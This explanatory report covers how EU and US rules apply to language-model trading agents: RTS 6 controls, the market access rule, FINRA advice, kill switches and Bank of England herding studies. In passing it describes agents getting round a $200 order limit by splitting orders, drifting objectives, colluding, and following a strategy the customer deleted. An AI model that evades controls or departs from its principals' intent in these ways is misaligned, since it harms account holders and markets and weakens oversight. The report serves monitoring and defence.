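The Bank of England is studying whether agents could destabilise whole markets. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (April 2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the Bank's tests would focus on herding.

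In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on June 30, Breeden (2026) warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She said the danger would be greater if their objectives drifted from the original ones. She added that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

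The Bank is working on a study called Project Logos with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. The study places language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers to find out which parts of an agent's design lead to herding. Researchers could use the same set-up to compare fleets that run on one model with fleets that run on several. Breeden gave no results in her speech.

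The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, returned to the subject in November and, according to Business Quarter, concluded that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each agent worked as intended. The committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far. According to the Bank of England report, recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and their interactions.

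A survey the Bank and the FCA published in October also suggests few firms give agents much freedom. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions people made and carried out. Only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter. The survey covers many uses besides trading and may not represent the whole sector. Retail trading could change faster than these firms do. The US head of the broker Moomoo expects that agents may account for a significant share of its trading by the end of 2026, Realtid reports.

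US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November of herd-like behaviour, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, said agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity. To detect collusion, a platform would need to look for competing market makers that keep their buying and selling prices unusually far apart, because counting simultaneous orders wouldn't reveal it.

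Breeden suggested exploring controls that would limit or stop trading across a market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown", but proposed no design. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). Nobody appears to have published a working design for a switch that would stop trading agents across a market.

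One of the main difficulties with a switch that stops only agents is identifying their orders, including those from a program on a customer's home computer. If owners could remove the label that marks an order as an agent's, the switch would miss the agents whose owners least wanted to stop. Existing market-wide circuit breakers avoid this problem because they stop everyone. US stock exchanges, for example, usually halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day.

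The switch could also make a crash worse. If agents are placing many of the buy orders, stopping them removes buyers when sellers most need them. If the switch also blocks agents' sales, owners can't reduce leveraged positions before liquidation. Allowing only risk-reducing orders would let owners reduce those positions, but it would also let every agent keep selling, which may be what caused the crash. Agents that know what triggers the halt might also sell early to get out before it.

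Someone would also need the authority to use the switch. A stock exchange can halt trading in its own market, but crypto tokens trade on exchanges in many countries, and some trade through blockchain programs that no operator can pause. Agents stopped on one exchange could keep trading elsewhere, and prices there might then fall faster.

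## What regulators require

Few rules mention AI trading agents, but financial firms that use them must still follow the rules for automated trading. In the EU, the main one is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6. In the United States, it is Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Both are binding. Regulators' recent publications on AI and agents are advice, which a firm can ignore as long as it meets the underlying rules.

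Both rules exist mainly to protect markets and financial firms. They give some protection to a private person who connects an agent to a brokerage account, but that person can still lose most of the money in the account without anyone breaking either rule.

### Which agents the EU rules cover

RTS 6 applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) interprets this term broadly, to include trading in which a computer determines any detail of an order beyond where to send it, such as whether to place it, when, at what price or in what quantity.

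Human approval doesn't take a firm outside the rules. If an agent proposes to buy 8 shares of ROAR at $100 and a trader clicks "approve", the agent has still chosen the quantity and the price. The firm would be outside the rules only if the agent just pointed out an opportunity, a person worked out the order, and no other algorithm carried it out.

ESMA wrote the briefing after the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which began with Citigroup's trading error. In 2024, ESMA and the national regulators examined firms' pre-trade checks and found that most firms had them, but their methods varied and weren't always robust. ESMA (2026) published the briefing on February 26 and described it as a nonbinding tool for supervisors. Firms don't have to comply with it or explain why they haven't. It still matters in practice because ESMA encourages national regulators to use it in inspections.

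A firm can't pass its duties to the company that supplies its language model. Under Article 4 of RTS 6, the firm remains fully responsible when it buys or rents software. ESMA adds that the contract should let the firm monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent.

### Limits before launch and on every order

Before an agent starts trading, the firm must test it separately from the firm's live systems, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the launch. Under Article 8, the firm must also limit the number of assets the agent trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of trading venues it uses.

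Article 15 requires automatic controls on orders. The table shows how these might look when scaled down to the $1,000 account. The limits are invented, because the European Commission lets each firm set its own.

| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| Price collar | No purchase more than 3 percent above the last price |
| Maximum order value | $200 |
| Maximum order volume | 5 shares |
| Message limit | 10 new, changed or cancelled orders per minute |
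| Execution throttle | After 3 purchases under one strategy, the system stops until a person re-enables it |

The execution throttle limits repeated trades, which language-model agents are prone to make. If an agent loses its notes and buys $100 of ROAR every 15 minutes, the throttle in the table stops it after $300. ESMA lets a firm leave out a control that isn't relevant, for example when a strategy has no preset repetition, if the firm justifies this in its annual self-assessment. A firm might claim this exemption because its agent decides afresh in every turn, but the agent in this example repeats its purchases because it decides afresh without a record of the earlier ones.

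ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which nobody on the trading desk can override, and soft blocks, which warn a trader who can then go ahead. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones too. It suggests making traders take an active step, such as retyping the order, to override a soft block. Such a step wouldn't slow down an autonomous agent, so the warning has to go to a person.

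An agent could also get around a $200 limit by splitting a $400 order into four orders of $100. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply the limits to the original order and the running total, as well as to each part. Article 15 lets a firm send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it.

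### Monitoring while the agent trades

Article 16 requires the firm to monitor algorithmic trading in real time during the hours it sends orders. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the relevant event. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, five seconds would have cost about $850,000.

The European Commission requires firms to respond to alerts "as soon as possible" but sets no fixed deadline. In the Citigroup case, the alerts were prompt but failed because nobody acted on them.

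The five-second limit is easy to apply to a sudden fault, such as a flood of orders. For a slow one, such as fills that cost 5 basis points more than before, it is unclear when the five seconds begin. A firm could reasonably count from the moment the detector crosses its threshold. A cumulative sum that needs ten days of data could then still meet the deadline. A monitor that asks a language model to judge each order might not, because the model can take longer than five seconds to answer.

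The trader in charge of the agent and an independent risk function both have to monitor it. According to ESMA, the head of the trading desk doesn't count as independent. If the agent trades around the clock and each role needs one person on duty, the firm needs at least 8.4 full-time employees, 4.2 for each role. Firms can outsource the independent role, which may be cheaper for small ones.

Under Article 12, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. This "kill functionality" is narrower than the kill switch described earlier, which also blocks new orders. Article 14 partly fills this gap by requiring plans for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market and for managing the remaining orders and positions.

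To stop one agent without stopping the others, a firm has to know which orders that agent sent. Article 12 therefore requires the firm to be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. A firm that runs 20 agents through one account needs to log each order with the name of the agent that sent it.

Article 17 requires the firm to compare its trading records with those of its brokers and trading venues, in real time if they supply the information in real time. The firm must also measure its market and credit risk continuously.

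Alerts for market manipulation have a later deadline, since manipulation often shows only in a pattern of orders. Article 13 requires automated surveillance of all trading through the firm's systems, including its clients' trading. The alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that next day if the process is partly manual. The firm should therefore learn within a day that an agent is repeatedly trading with itself, whatever the cause.

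### The annual review

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires the firm to assess and validate its algorithms, strategies, controls and governance once a year. The risk management function writes a report, internal auditors check it if the firm has them, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix every deficiency in the report. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and state whether they comply with each one.

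The review includes a stress test under Article 10, in which the firm tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. If the busiest hour had 6,000 messages, the firm might test 12,000 in an hour. After a quiet six months, the doubled figure could still be well below the load in a crash. A firm with a longer record can use its worst day instead.

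RTS 6 therefore already requires both a point-in-time annual review and ongoing monitoring of the agent, and doing one well doesn't exempt a firm from the other.

### Changes to the agent

The firm must record when it made a material change to its trading software, what the change was, who made it and who approved it. Article 11 also requires a person chosen by senior management to review any material change before it goes live.

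An investment firm would find this hard to reconcile with automatic strategy changes like those in *AllPath*. To let an agent revise its own rules, the firm would have to limit it to immaterial changes or put a person back in the process.

ESMA defines a material change as one that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance. Its examples include new decision rules, different alert thresholds, a replaced data feed and a retrained machine-learning component. By this definition, a new version of the language model would normally count as material, and an edit to the prompt might too.

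If the provider replaces the model without telling the firm, the firm can't record or approve the change, but it remains responsible for how the agent trades. Firms can reduce this risk by using fixed model versions and regularly replaying saved prompts.

ESMA also warns that a series of small changes can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm retests its agent only when a single edit raises the share of fast-rising assets among the agent's purchases by more than 5 percentage points. Ten edits that add 2 points each would raise the share by 20 points without a retest. If the firm instead compared every new version with a frozen baseline, the last version it fully tested, the third edit would trigger a retest. ESMA doesn't prescribe a method for detecting cumulative changes.

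It is less clear what a firm should count as one strategy. ESMA criticises firms that lump many activities together and firms that claim to have thousands of strategies. A firm with a fleet like DX's first could make either mistake. Testing one shared template would miss the effects of the customers' own instructions, but testing every customer's version in full might cost too much.

### What ESMA writes about AI

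Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the EU directive behind it, mentions AI. According to the ESMA briefing, algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so that law's strictest duties don't apply to it, but the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. A trading system that deals directly with people may have to meet disclosure rules.

ESMA instead connects AI to duties that firms already have. Supervisors should check how a firm's annual self-assessment takes AI into account. When setting pre-trade limits, firms should also consider that a conventional algorithm may be acting on signals from generative AI.

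ESMA expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is the hardest expectation to meet with a language-model agent. ESMA derives this from Article 2, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of the algorithms. A firm can learn more from an experiment than from the agent's own explanation. For example, it can repeat a decision many times with and without a certain headline and compare the orders.

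### The US market access rule

The SEC adopted its rule in 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, including those that let customers use this access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) announced the rule, which the SEC later applied to Knight Capital. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to do several things:

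- reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit for the customer or for the broker as a whole
- reject orders that are outside set price or size limits or look like duplicates
- allow only approved people and accounts to use the trading system
- send surveillance staff an immediate report of every trade.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a $200 order limit that a customer writes into an agent's prompt doesn't count as one of the broker's controls, even if the agent always obeys it. The broker can hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but remains responsible for them.

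The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Like RTS 6, the rule combines periodic review with continuous controls. But it sets no deadline in seconds, doesn't require a kill switch and doesn't mention testing new versions of an algorithm. This gives a US broker more freedom in how it complies, but leaves outsiders with fewer specific requirements to judge it against.

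The financial limits protect the broker's own money. Suppose a customer holds 50 ROAR shares bought at $100 with $1,000 of collateral and $4,000 of borrowed money. If the price falls overnight to $75, the shares are worth $3,750. The customer has lost the whole $1,000 and owes another $250, which the broker loses if the customer can't pay. The rule is meant to limit that kind of exposure, which an agent doesn't create by gradually losing a customer's own cash.

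### FINRA's suggestions for agents

FINRA has given US brokers more specific advice on agents, but it hasn't made new rules for them. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA (2025) warns that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, or reason in so many steps that nobody can easily trace the outcome. It suggests that firms consider:

- how to monitor which systems and data an agent uses
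- where a person should be involved
- how to keep track of the agent's actions and decisions
- how to limit what the agent can do.

For generative AI in general, FINRA mentions saving prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check the outputs regularly. A log like the one described earlier would cover the first two. FINRA's list of technology practices includes giving every account, even one used by software, only the access it needs. For a trading agent, this could mean permission to trade shares but not to withdraw money.

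The FINRA report says it creates no new legal requirements. Ruppert repeats this in his post on agents, but adds that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. He also notes that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision relies on. A broker may therefore choose not to save its agent's prompts, but it must still supervise its business, and without the prompts it may struggle to prove that it did.

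This advice is for agents that brokers develop or use. It doesn't clearly apply to an outside agent that a Robinhood customer connects, because that agent belongs to the customer. It applies more clearly to the agents inside Robinhood's own app, since Robinhood supplies the software and offers the choice of models.

### Questions from Congress

Some members of Congress want the SEC to say who is responsible for customers' agents. On June 23, 2026, less than a month after Robinhood's launch, Foster and Sherman (2026) wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins on behalf of a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee. They acknowledged that agents could help investors make faster and better-informed decisions, but said agentic trading raised serious questions about investor protection and brokers' duties.

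*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) says the lawmakers' letter asked the SEC what legal responsibilities brokers, AI developers and the agents themselves have, and whether it had evaluated the risks. The lawmakers requested a reply by July 31. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) counts 13 questions in the letter and names seven signatories, but Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) counts eight signatories.

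One question is when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an investment adviser, because registration could change who does the monitoring. Registered advisers have legal duties to their clients, so a developer that had to register as one could no longer leave all the oversight to the customer.

The lawmakers also challenged Robinhood's description of connected agents as third-party tools. Finder reports their concern that this description could let brokers avoid the usual protections for investors. They warned of herding and urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The letter is a request for information and doesn't change anyone's duties.

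### A private user's agent

Suppose a US customer connects an agent to a brokerage account with $1,000 in cash and no borrowing. The table shows which of the agent's faults the market access rule requires the broker to deal with.

| What the agent does | The broker's duty under the rule |
|---|---|
| Orders $50,000 of ROAR | Reject the order if it exceeds the customer's credit limit |
| Sends the same order ten times in a second | Reject orders that look like duplicates |
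| Buys $100 of ROAR every 15 minutes because it has lost its notes | Probably none while the cash lasts |
| Follows a strategy that the customer has deleted | None |
| Loses 0.2 percent a day on poor trades | None |
| Trades differently after the provider changes the model | None |

The rule doesn't require anyone to detect the last three faults, and the broker may not be able to detect them without seeing the agent's prompt and notes. Other US rules may also apply. For example, brokers that recommend trades to private customers have further duties, which is another reason it matters whether the agent is the customer's tool or the broker's service.

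Finder reports that under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all the risk of their agent's trades and of what happens to their data after it leaves Robinhood's systems. The average agentic account holds around $1,700 and would lose about $200 in a quarter if it lost 0.2 percent a day. Few people would go to court over that amount, even if they could show that a model change had caused the loss.

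In the EU, the broker's duties depend on how the customer's agent is connected. With "direct electronic access", a customer sends orders to a trading venue under the broker's trading code. Article 20 requires the broker to apply its own pre-trade checks and live monitoring to these orders, with limits that only the broker can change. If the customer isn't an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for compliance.

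A private customer's agent probably doesn't have this kind of access, because its orders usually go through the broker's ordinary order system. The broker may still be responsible under another passage in the briefing, where ESMA treats a firm that executes orders from someone else's algorithm as engaging in algorithmic trading itself. ESMA's example involves two firms, so it is unclear whether the same applies when the algorithm belongs to a private customer.

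Even if it does, the broker would have to look for disorderly trading, manipulation and breaches of its risk limits. It wouldn't have to check whether the agent was following the customer's strategy.

Regulation has larger gaps for crypto. The market access rule covers securities and RTS 6 covers financial instruments, so the memecoins in the first DX fleet were probably outside both. A person whose agent trades from their own wallet on a blockchain exchange may not have a broker.

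### Legal duties and monitoring tasks

The table matches the main duties with the monitoring tasks that help a firm meet them. Most duties also require written procedures and a responsible person. Private users have no such duties, but they can use the right-hand column as a checklist.

| Legal duty | Where it comes from | Monitoring task |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits before launch | RTS 6, Article 8 | Choose limits on assets, orders, positions and venues, and start with small orders |
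| Reject faulty or excessive orders | RTS 6, Article 15; market access rule, (c)(1) | Run pre-trade checks in code just before the market, and count the rejections |
| Keep control of the limits | Market access rule, (d); RTS 6, Article 20, for direct electronic access | Store the limits where neither the agent nor the customer can change them |
| Monitor live, with alerts within five seconds | RTS 6, Article 16 | Run detectors on orders and positions, check the monitor's heartbeat, and name two independent people to respond |
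| Report trades to surveillance staff immediately | Market access rule, (c)(2) | Send each fill to the monitoring screen as it happens |
| Cancel all open orders at once | RTS 6, Article 12 | Keep a separate kill switch that also blocks new orders, and test it |
| Reconcile records and measure risk | RTS 6, Article 17 | Compare the log with the broker's records after every fill, and calculate risk for the whole account |
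| Look for market manipulation | RTS 6, Article 13 | Flag self-matches and suspicious order patterns by the next trading day |
| Record and review material changes | RTS 6, Articles 5 and 11 | Log the model, prompt and settings, and compare each new version with the frozen baseline |
| Review everything once a year | RTS 6, Articles 9 and 10; market access rule, (e) | Validate the agent, plant faults to test the controls, and run a stress test at twice the recent peak |
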